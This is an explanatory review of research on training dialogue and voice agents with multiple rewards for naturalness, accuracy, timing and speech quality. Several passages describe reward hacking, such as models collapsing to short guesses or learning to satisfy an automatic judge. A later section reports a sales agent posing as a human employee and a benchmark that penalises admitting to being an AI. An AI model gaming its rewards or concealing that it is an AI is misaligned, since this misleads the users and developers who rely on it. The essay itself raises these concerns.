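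Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Reward Hacking* why weights and normalisation may not be enough. Suppose a model can either give a short guess, which always earns one point for brevity, or work through the problem, which earns one point for correctness 90% of the time. If no answer can earn both, guessing earns 1 point and working earns an average of 0.9. They proved that an idealised version of GRPO ends up always guessing, even if it starts out mostly working through the problem. MO-GRPO collapsed in the same way.

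Their remedy also withholds the secondary reward until the model has earned the main one. To choose the main reward, they briefly train on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, because large changes often indicate shortcuts. With this method and a brevity reward, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the team added the rewards together. Its answers were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained only on correctness.

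These experiments used mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but chatbots could have the same problem. A warm tone is probably easier to learn than factual accuracy, so training on a plain sum of rewards for the two might mostly teach warmth.

### A sales agent that had to get its sums right

ByteDance faced a similar conflict in its customer service and telephone sales. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents for the company's video app Douyin, including one that offers loans. The agent has to sound natural and use the customer's details correctly. For example, borrowing 10,000 yuan for 30 days at 19.8% a year costs 162.74 yuan in interest, and a friendly reply that gives any other figure is wrong.

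The team first added a reward for correct reasoning to one for the quality of the reply. The resulting model did worse on both than models trained on either reward alone. Training also became less stable, with the standard deviation of reasoning accuracy rising from 0.030 to 0.073.

The team's solution, called MORE, splits each training step in two. The model first does exercises based on a customer's profile. In some it fills in a hidden detail, such as a credit limit, and in others it makes a calculation. The reward is

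$$0.5\,r_{\text{detail}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{calculation}}$$

where each term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The team then freezes a copy of the model and uses it as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the KL penalty while training the replies with GRPO. The penalty keeps the model close to a version that has just practised its sums. This is looser than the constraints of Moskovitz and colleagues, because it sets no minimum level of accuracy.

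For the replies themselves, DeepSeek-R1 scores naturalness, consistency with the profile and conversation, fidelity to what the customer said, coverage of the customer's needs, and redundancy. Another program measures word overlap with a human agent's reply. After rescaling each score to between 0 and 1, the team ranks the $n$ rewards by how strongly each would change the model (the size of its gradient) and sets the weights by rank:

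$$\lambda_j = 1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}(j)-1}{n},\qquad R(y)=\sum_j\lambda_j r_j(y)$$

With five rewards, the weights would be 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The team ranks the gradients because ranks are less sensitive to noise than the gradients themselves. MO-GRPO evens out the influence of the rewards, whereas this rule gives the most weight to the reward with the largest gradient. The weights change with the conversation. Reasoning tends to get more weight when a question involves numbers, and naturalness tends to get more in open-ended exchanges.

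The team then removed one part of the method at a time. These are DeepSeek-R1's scores for the sales agent, where higher is better:

| Training | Naturalness | Reasoning | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human agents | 0.77 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.43 |
| DPO | 1.16 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| MORE | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| MORE without adaptive weights | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
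| MORE with exercises and replies trained together | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| MORE without the exercises | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

Naturalness was 1.43 without the exercises. It fell to 1.22 when the agent trained on the exercises and replies together, and rose to 1.65 when the exercises came first. The two goals were therefore compatible, but only in that order. Adaptive weights made an even larger difference, and without them the agent sounded less natural than the DPO version.

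DeepSeek-R1 produced these scores using the same prompts it had used for the rewards, which gives MORE an advantage over imitation and DPO. The ablations are a fairer comparison because those versions also trained on DeepSeek-R1's scores.

Human judgements support the main result. Professional annotators from a service that checks content for ByteDance's products marked 241 replies from each model as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. They rated MORE above imitation, DPO and another multi-reward method on every criterion, including naturalness. The annotators agreed substantially with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.66), and the rank correlation between their ratings and the LLM judge's was 0.77. They did not rate the versions with parts removed, so the evidence for adaptive weights and training order comes from DeepSeek-R1 alone.

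In 14-day tests on real customers, the share who completed a transaction on the day of the call rose 16.53% in relative terms. In customer service, satisfaction rose 1.12%, and the agent passed 1.83% fewer conversations to human staff. These tests compared MORE with scripted sales calls and a system that looked up stored answers, so they show the benefit of the whole system and don't isolate the effect of its naturalness reward. Customers may also accept or refuse a loan for reasons unrelated to how human the agent sounds.

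### Chatting like a friend

In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to pass for a person in Chinese private messages. Their system, AnthroDial, gives the model a character, a relationship and a situation. The model writes each message, sets the delay before sending it, and can also stay silent.

A conversation fails if the model mentions being an AI or copies an earlier message exactly. Otherwise, Qwen3.5-397B, a large language model, evaluates it using a checklist covering ten skills. Five apply to each message: style, length, character, knowledge limits and rhythm. The other five apply to the whole conversation: remembering facts, fitting the situation, responding to emotion, being proactive and developing the conversation. Some checks reward the model for doing less, such as not over-explaining or not showing expertise that its character would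 not have.

The team first had the models imitate 16,436 examples from conversations that had met its standards, then trained them with GRPO. Each group of five skills has the reward

$$R = 0.9\sum_k \alpha_k s_k + 0.1\prod_k a_k$$

The score $s_k$ is between 0 and 1, and $a_k$ is 1 only if the model passes every check for skill $k$. The second term, an all-pass signal, adds 0.1 if there are no failures on any skill. If the weights $\alpha_k$ are equal and the model scores 1 on four skills and 0.8 on the fifth, its reward is 0.864, compared with 1 for a perfect result. Without the all-pass signal, the 0.8 would lower the reward by only 0.04.

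The weights shift towards the model's weakest skills:

$$\alpha_k \propto \rho_k\,(1.2-\theta_k)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(s_k-\theta_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the skill's fixed importance and $\theta_k$ is a running estimate of how good the model is at it. The middle factor is 0.5 for a skill at 0.7 and 0.25 for one at 0.95, so the weaker skill counts twice as much. The last factor lowers the weight when a score is far above or below the model's usual level, so an unusually good performance on a weak skill also counts for less. The parameter $\sigma_k$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance from that level. This factor comes from the educational idea that people learn best from tasks near their current level.

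In the final reward, the message skills count for 70% and the conversation skills for 30%. The shifting weights determine only 30% of the reward, and fixed weights determine the rest.

Qwen3.5-397B judged 100 conversations per model. The percentages leave out conversations that failed outright:

| Model | Conversations passing every check | Messages passing all message checks | Conversations passing all conversation checks | Conversations passing on proactivity |
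|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 32.0% | 81.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| 27 billion parameters, untuned | 16.0% | 74.9% | 74.0% | 98.0% |
| After imitation | 19.0% | 76.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 39.0% | 88.1% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| 9 billion parameters, untuned | 0.0% | 54.8% | 1.1% | 58.2% |
| After imitation | 13.0% | 78.7% | 32.0% | 73.0% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 18.4% | 83.6% | 39.8% | 74.5% |

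For the larger model, GRPO doubled the share of conversations with no faults, but almost all of the improvement was in individual messages. A moderate gain per message adds up over a conversation. If a conversation had six messages that passed or failed independently, all six would pass 20% of the time at the per-message pass rate before GRPO and 47% of the time at the rate after it.

After imitation training, the smaller model was weakest at remembering facts. That skill started with about twice the extra weight of the other conversation skills, but its average score rose only from 0.70 to 0.71, and the other four conversation scores fell slightly. All five message scores rose. Song and colleagues did not train a version with only fixed weights, so their results don't show whether shifting the weights helped.

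The larger model's lead over Gemini-3.5-Flash is 7 points in 100 conversations, which could easily be chance, but the increase from 19% to 39% is much too large for that. No person rated any of the conversations, and the evaluation used the same judge, checklist, and pairings of characters and situations as training. The models may have learned to score well with this judge in familiar scenes, and people might not find them more human-like.

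### Predicting which objectives conflict

The larger model also became more passive. Its pass rate for proactivity, which includes asking follow-up questions and suggesting topics, fell from 97% to 88%. The reward for short messages may have discouraged it from saying more, although the team didn't test this.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) looked for ways to predict such conflicts before training. They paired helpfulness with other objectives and trained models using a version of DPO with a weight that balances the two. For each pair, they first took two measurements that require little compute. The conflict rate is how often the two objectives favour different answers in the training data. The score correlation measures whether the starting model's answers that score higher on one objective also score higher on the other.

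| Objective paired with helpfulness | Who scored the training data | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| Longer answers | People | 22.6% | −0.16 | One |
| Shorter answers | People | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |
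| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 16.4% | 0.88 | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | 0.81 | None |

The measurements worked well on data scored by people. A single model could improve in helpfulness and correctness together, while making answers shorter reduced helpfulness. On GPT-4's data, the measurements suggested that the objectives were fairly compatible, but training never improved both.

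Part of that apparent conflict came from the extremely long, repetitive answers the models had learned to produce, some averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition without retraining the models, answers became 59% shorter on average and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. This doesn't prove the objectives are compatible, because the reward model may simply give repetitive text lower scores. The experiments tested two objectives at a time, with one training run per setting and no human ratings of the results.

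A theoretical result in Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, also suggests that similar objectives are easier to learn together. Their method trains a separate copy of the model on each reward and repeatedly merges the copies, but they did not test it on dialogue.

Chatbot developers could make the same measurements on impressions of a conversation. Enjoyability and ease probably don't need separate weights, because they overlapped heavily in the Japanese questionnaire data. Human-likeness and helpfulness may need them, because people chatting with friends write short messages and leave a lot out.

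### Do users want human-like replies?

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, found that users of general chatbots tend to prefer replies that sound less human. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2 to estimate whether a text $s$ is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

$$\mathrm{HumT}(s)=\log\frac{P(\text{he said } s)+P(\text{she said } s)}{P(\text{it said } s)}$$

The formula here leaves out an averaging step. "Hello!" gets a positive score, and computer code gets a negative one. The scores agreed well enough with four human annotators' judgements to be useful for comparing large sets of texts.

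The team applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples, including five datasets in which people or models had chosen between replies. The preferred replies had lower HumT in all five, but the difference was small, reaching about 4% in PRISM, which has many conversations about politics, religion and other matters of values. For greetings, the preferred replies were about 3% more human-like, but this was not statistically significant.

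The replies in these comparisons differ in more than tone. In one example, the preferred reply to a programming question explains what to do, while the other just offers to help. Users may have wanted the information and not cared how human the reply sounded.

A more direct test gave a weaker result. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less human-like, training it on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply also had lower HumT. For each of 500 prompts, three people compared its reply with the original model's. The majority preferred the less human-like model in 40% of cases and the original in 36%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test suggests that a chatbot can drop much of its human-like tone without becoming less popular.

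The annotators' comments show why opinions were divided. Some liked the original model for being friendly and engaging, while others found it too friendly or wordy. One objected, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry", because an AI has no feelings. But they were judging general-purpose assistants in English, and the team cites other research in which people favoured more empathetic language for emotional support. People who use a companion app may well enjoy small talk that would irritate them in an answer about code.

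Training for human-likeness can also conflict with being honest that the user is talking to an AI. In an example from Li, Xiang and colleagues, the sales agent introduces itself as a customer manager and gives an employee number. Song and colleagues write that a deployed system should tell users it is an AI, but in their benchmark a model fails if it mentions this during the conversation. An on-screen notice could tell users at the start, but the model would still have learned to avoid the subject if a user asked.

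## Naturalness in spoken dialogue trained on several rewards, 2026

A spoken reply can go wrong in more ways than a written one. A voice agent can choose a natural reply, such as "Oh no, what happened?", but say it in a metallic voice, slur the words, sound delighted, or start while the user is still talking. Most of these faults don't show up in a transcript, so developers of spoken systems need rewards for voice quality, intelligibility, emotion and timing as well as for the words.

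*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Arora, Tian and colleagues, uses rewards for all of these except timing, which other teams have studied separately.

### Scoring a voice

Listeners usually rate synthetic speech from 1 to 5, and the average is its mean opinion score. UTMOS, a program trained on ratings from a 2022 competition, predicts this score from a recording. Developers already use its predictions as a reward. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) took its reward from UTMOS, although the title refers to human feedback.

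Word error rate measures intelligibility. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a program compares the transcript with the words the agent meant to say:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $N$ the number of intended words. If the intended words are "I can meet you at ten" and the recogniser outputs "I can't meet you at ten", one word in six is wrong, a rate of 16.7%. Arora and colleagues took the intended words from the agent's planned reply, so a reply that makes no sense can still get a perfect score of 0 if it is spoken clearly.

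To measure emotion, the team used a program that turns the emotional tone of a recording into a list of numbers. They compared each system's speech with the person's actual reply in the recorded conversation, ranked the systems from most to least similar, and averaged the ranks, so a lower emotion rank is better.

### Four sets of preference pairs

The main agent handles each turn in three steps. It transcribes the user, writes a reply and then speaks it. The team gave it real telephone conversations from Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours, and had it write ten replies at each turn and speak each reply ten times. Automatic scores then sorted the results into 165,700 pairs for DPO:

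| Preference set | Pairs | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 51,100 | LLM judge's score above 6 out of 10, with little repetition | Score below 5, or too much repetition |
| Audio quality | 32,000 | Recording with the highest UTMOS | Recording with the lowest UTMOS |
| Intelligibility | 61,000 | Lowest word error rate, and no more than 25% | Word error rate at least 5 points higher |
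| Emotion | 21,600 | Tone most like the human speaker's | Tone least like it, with a gap of at least 2% |

The last three sets keep the words the same within each pair, for a reason that is clear from how the model's probabilities break down. For a conversation $H$, a written reply $S$ and its audio $Y$,

$$\log\pi(Y\mid H)\approx\log\pi(S\mid H)+\log\pi(Y\mid H,S)$$

The first term covers the words of a reply, and the second covers their delivery. DPO uses the difference between the accepted and rejected replies, so when both have the same words, the first term cancels and only the delivery affects training. If the words differed, the agent could learn to raise its UTMOS score by avoiding awkward surnames.

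For the pairs about meaning, the team instead trained only on the first term. Training on the words and the audio together brought no further improvement.

### One preference for a reply spoken in blocks

The team also trained a duplex agent, which can listen while it speaks. It produces speech in two-second blocks and has to start a sentence before it has planned the end. Scoring each block separately would be difficult, because nobody can judge a block like "Well, I suppose" without hearing the rest of the reply.

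Arora and colleagues therefore kept one preference per reply and added up the log-probabilities of its blocks:

$$\log\pi(Y\mid H)=\sum_b\log\pi(Y_b\mid H_b)$$

$H_b$ is everything both sides have said before block $b$. The sum replaces the reply's log-probability in the DPO loss, which otherwise stays the same. If the tuned model is 1.5, 0.8 and 2 times as likely as the untuned model to produce a reply's three blocks, it is 2.4 times as likely to produce the whole reply. The loss weights every block equally, so when a reply is rejected for a bad ending, training also makes its good opening less likely.

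For the duplex agent, the LLM judge's score rose only from 5.95 to 6.00. Perplexity fell from 42.3 to 25.0, and the agent's replies shared more words with human replies. The paper reports no audio, emotion or timing scores for this agent, so the experiment shows that the loss works with blocks but not that the agent became easier to talk to.

### Single and joint rewards

For the agent that waits its turn, the team compared training on one preference set with training on several. In the second row, each figure comes from a model trained only for that measure:

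| Training | UTMOS | Word error rate | LLM judge (0–10) | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 2.16 | 6.1% | 6.18 | 2.29 |
| Matching reward only | 3.06 | 3.3% | 6.33 | 1.98 |
| Meaning, audio quality and intelligibility | 2.85 | 1.0% | 6.29 | – |
| All four | 2.85 | 1.7% | 6.33 | 3.00 |

Each reward improved its own measure when used alone. Joint training kept most of the UTMOS gain and nearly all of the gain in the judge's score, so one agent could improve on several measures at once.

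The judge's score rose by only 0.15, although the increase was statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from fewer bad replies. After training on meaning alone, the share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%, and the replies were less repetitive. The tuned model's win rate was 55.4%, counting ties as half a win. The judge was a smaller model from the same Qwen family as the one used to choose the training pairs, so the two may favor some of the same kinds of replies.

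Joint training reduced the word error rate more than the intelligibility pairs did alone, which the paper doesn't explain. The joint models learned from more than twice as many pairs, which may have helped, and the audio-quality pairs may have made their speech clearer. The pairs about meaning may also have led the agent to choose simpler replies, such as "Yeah, I know", which would lower the error rate without making its speech clearer. Having all the models read the same sentences would show whether simpler replies explain the difference. The rates for every version of the agent are also lower than single recordings would give, because the agent recorded each reply ten times and kept the recording with the fewest errors.

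### Why emotion got worse

Training on emotion alone improved the emotion rank from 2.29 to 1.98, but training on all four sets worsened it to 3.00. The five systems' average ranks add up to 15, as they would if the team ranked all five together, so 3.00 is the middle rank. The joint model ranked behind the untuned model and a simpler baseline, but its tone may have been only slightly less like the human speaker's.

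Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward for meaning encouraged safe, generic replies that left less room for emotion. In one example, a user began to describe a problem with going into teaching. The person in the recording asked which grade the user taught, while the tuned agent answered, "Yeah, I think that's true." Yoshida and colleagues saw a similar drift toward dull responses in text.

This explanation is plausible, but other causes could produce the same result. Only 13% of the pairs were about emotion, so the pairs for the other rewards may have outweighed them. UTMOS might also score a clean, even delivery higher than an excited one.

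The quickest test, which needs no new training, is to measure the emotion rank of the model trained only on the reward for meaning, which the paper doesn't report. If that reward is responsible, this model should also rank worse than the untuned model. The team could also have the untuned and joint models speak the same sentences. If the joint model still sounded flatter, training must have changed its voice as well as its choice of words. Training on the three audio sets without the pairs about meaning would show whether the emotion rank recovers.

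In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) train words and voice differently. They apply preferences only to what the agent says, improve its voice through separate anchoring, and adjust the balance between the two during training. They report consistent gains in both meaning and expressiveness.

### UTMOS against human listeners

Arora and colleagues report only automatic scores. The January 2026 version of the paper includes no listening test in its main text or appendix, and it lists the reliance on automatic evaluators as a limitation. The evidence on whether people would find the tuned voice more natural therefore depends on how well UTMOS predicts their opinions. The team also trained each version only once.

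Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had six modern commercial speech systems speak 120 replies that actors had improvised as customer-service staff, in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. Listeners heard the customer, then two versions of the reply. Half chose the version that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the agent they would rather talk to. In all, 654 people took part.

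When listeners compared recordings from two systems, they were less likely to find the one with the higher UTMOS score more human. UTMOS also gave the actors lower scores than all six systems, although listeners found the actors the most human. Two other programs, UTMOSv2 and NISQA, also scored the actors below all six systems, and none of the three programs reliably predicted which agent people would rather talk to.

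The rise from 2.16 to 3.06 may still mean something, because a score near 2 probably reflects faults that anyone can hear. Commercial voices are all fairly clean, which leaves UTMOS little to measure. UTMOS may be useful for removing noise and distortion but a poor guide once they are gone. *Motion-Omni* (2026), which describes a system that generates speech and body movement together, reports UTMOSv2 scores but warns that they do not replace a listening test.

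Overoptimisation is another risk. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, altered recordings slightly to raise the scores of four predictors without improving the sound, and found UTMOS scores the hardest to inflate. UTMOS is a reasonable reward by that standard, but they ran no listening test either.

Listeners' preferences were also different from their judgements of human-likeness. They chose a system over the actor in 19% of comparisons when asked which sounded more human, but in 36% when asked which they would rather talk to. The most popular system, Cartesia, was level with the actors on preference, at 49%. The two questions also ranked the systems differently:

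| System | Chance of beating an average system on human-likeness | Chance of beating an average system on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

Faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses were associated with higher ratings for both human-likeness and preference, while more varied pitch was associated only with preference. Girard and colleagues point out that a bored employee may sound more human than an enthusiastic one without being someone customers want to speak to. Rewarding human-likeness alone could therefore make a service agent less appealing.

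Differences between the eight voices of one system were about three quarters as large as differences between systems, so a test with one voice per system could easily pick the wrong system. The study covered only the voice, since every system read out words that a person had already chosen.

### Learning from recordings of people

A reward model can learn from examples of how people talk instead of predicting a quality rating. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 13,356 pairs of spoken conversations.

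In 10,856 pairs, the accepted version is a recording of people speaking and the rejected version is a synthetic copy with the same words. Most of the recordings are podcasts and interviews from YouTube, and the rest are acted or scripted dialogues. The model learns about rhythm, intonation and emotion from these pairs.

The other 2,500 pairs are about colloquialness, which is how much a conversation sounds like talk rather than writing. Language models wrote dialogues in a formal written style and then rewrote them with fillers, fragments and phrases such as "oh" and "yeah". The same speech system read both versions, so voice quality could not be used to identify the more colloquial one.

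One model learned both criteria, with an instruction telling it which to apply. The training loss for an accepted score $r^+$ and a rejected score $r^-$ is

$$-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)+\lambda(r^++r^-)^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which lets the whole scale drift during training. The second term prevents this. With the paper's $\lambda=0.01$, it adds 1 to the loss for scores of 6 and 4 and nothing for 1 and −1. The second term lowered the average accepted score from about 5.0 to 0.3 and slightly improved accuracy.

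On held-out pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version scored the accepted conversation higher 96.7% of the time:

| Judge | Human or synthetic voice | Spoken or written style |
|---|---|---|
| SDiaReward | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1% | 98.0% |
| SageLM | 50.8% | 49.6% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The general models recognised spoken style easily, probably because it shows in the words, but GPT-4o could hardly tell a person from a synthetic copy.

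SageLM's result is surprising because the model was built specifically to judge speech. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SageLM* that it agreed with human evaluators 82.79% of the time. But they trained it on synthetic speech, to judge qualities such as helpfulness and whether the voice followed a requested style. A judge's high agreement with people on one set of questions is evidently weak evidence that it will agree with them on another.

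The same caution applies to the 96.7%, because it measures agreement with labels that Lu and colleagues assigned automatically, always counting human recordings and spoken-style versions as better. To check the labels, the team had three people judge each of 75 pairs. The judges agreed with the labels 83.5% of the time overall, and 76.7% of the time on the 20 pairs chosen at random. The model therefore matches the labels more often than people do, and on ordinary pairs it would probably agree with a human judge only about three quarters of the time. That estimate could easily be off by ten points or more, because it is based on only 20 pairs.

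Lu and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to detect traces of a particular speech system instead of natural delivery. On three systems that had not supplied training data, its accuracy stayed between 90.9% and 98.3%, while a program built to detect fake audio scored 38.6% on one of them. These results make it less likely that the model simply detects such traces, but all of the tests compared a person with a machine.

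The team has not yet used SDiaReward to train an agent. An agent in training produces only synthetic speech, so the reward model would have to rank two synthetic voices saying the same thing. The agent might learn to add "uh" and "yeah" throughout its replies. It might also learn to imitate a podcast, because among correctly preferred recordings, those from YouTube typically scored about 0.8 and scripted ones about −0.24. The model processes at most 30 seconds of a conversation, while the average conversation in the dataset lasts 40.

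### Judging when to speak

SDiaReward's training data has speakers taking strict turns. In real conversation people interrupt, overlap and say "uh-huh" while the other person is talking, a signal of attention known as a backchannel. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, trained a model to judge such conversations by listening to each speaker on a separate track. It looks for three kinds of error:

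| Error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Wrong content | The agent contradicts what came before, or forgets the user's correction after an interruption |
| Too quick to react | The agent starts talking during a short pause, or stops because the user said "uh-huh" |
| Too slow to react | The agent leaves a long silence, or talks on when the user tries to interrupt |

The model writes one analysis of content and another of timing, then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. It learned mainly from 6,361 synthetic conversations with planned errors, along with 389 real ones labelled by human experts.

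The new model was 98.5% accurate on synthetic conversations like those in its training data. On real conversations labeled by humans, it was 86.8% accurate for 53 between people and 77.3% for 44 between a person and a voice agent. GPT-4o did better on the conversations between people, with 92.5%, but most of those were good, so a judge that rates nearly every conversation as good will score well. On a measure that weights good and bad conversations equally, the new model was slightly ahead (0.69 against 0.65).

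The set with voice agents matters more for training, because it contains the faults a reward should catch. The new model judged 34 of the 44 conversations correctly, compared with 30 for GPT-4o. The lead is small, and the accuracy may not hold for ordinary use because testers deliberately provoked failures in about half of the conversations. Without the real training conversations, the new model would have judged only 25 correctly. Experts also compared the models' written explanations for 40 conversations and preferred the new model's in 55% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 40% and GPT-4o's in 5%.

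Chen and colleagues did not use their model to train an agent either. They warn that a score of 0 or 1 may provide too little information, since an agent with perfect timing and one wrong fact gets the same 0 as one that fails at everything. Separate scores for content and timing would avoid this, and the two written analyses would be a natural basis for them.

### Training an agent's timing

In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues trained an agent with rewards for timing. They argue that duplex agents often reason poorly because they learn timing and content together by imitating casual conversation. Their method, DuplexPO, takes an agent that already answers well and trains it only in short windows around moments when someone starts speaking, interrupts or gives a backchannel.

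The reward is a weighted sum of hand-written formulas. The one for starting a turn is

$$R_{\text{start}}=\exp\Big(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is how many seconds earlier or later the agent starts than the person in the recording, and $\sigma$ sets how strict the reward is. If $\sigma$ were half a second, a reply half a second late would earn 0.61 and one a full second late 0.14. Other terms reward well-timed backchannels and penalise talking on after an interruption. GRPO then updates the agent.

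On a benchmark with hesitant speakers, training with rewards cut the average delay before a reply from 7.33 to 0.24 seconds, while training the agent to imitate the same conversations without a reward increased it to 14.24 seconds. The reward-trained agent talked over the user 5% of the time when it started speaking, down from 8%, and gave way to the user every time, up from 64.8%. Its scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions also rose slightly.

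Li and colleagues write that users perceive agents with higher timing scores as more natural, but their main comparison used Gemini 3.0 Pro as the judge. Gemini chose the tuned agent in 76.9% of conversations from one collection and, excluding ties, in 69.3% from another. It was given timestamps, transcripts and summary timing statistics, so it was likely to favour an agent trained to improve those statistics. The reward also treats one person's timing as correct, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that good timing varies between speakers, languages and settings.

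Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) showed in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* that people can evaluate whole spoken conversations, not just single turns. They tuned a duplex agent on preferences, deployed it and had people assess it. They concluded that natural real-time speech depends on carefully balancing different aspects of the interaction. For example, an agent rewarded only for giving way to the user could get the maximum reward by falling silent whenever the user said "uh-huh".
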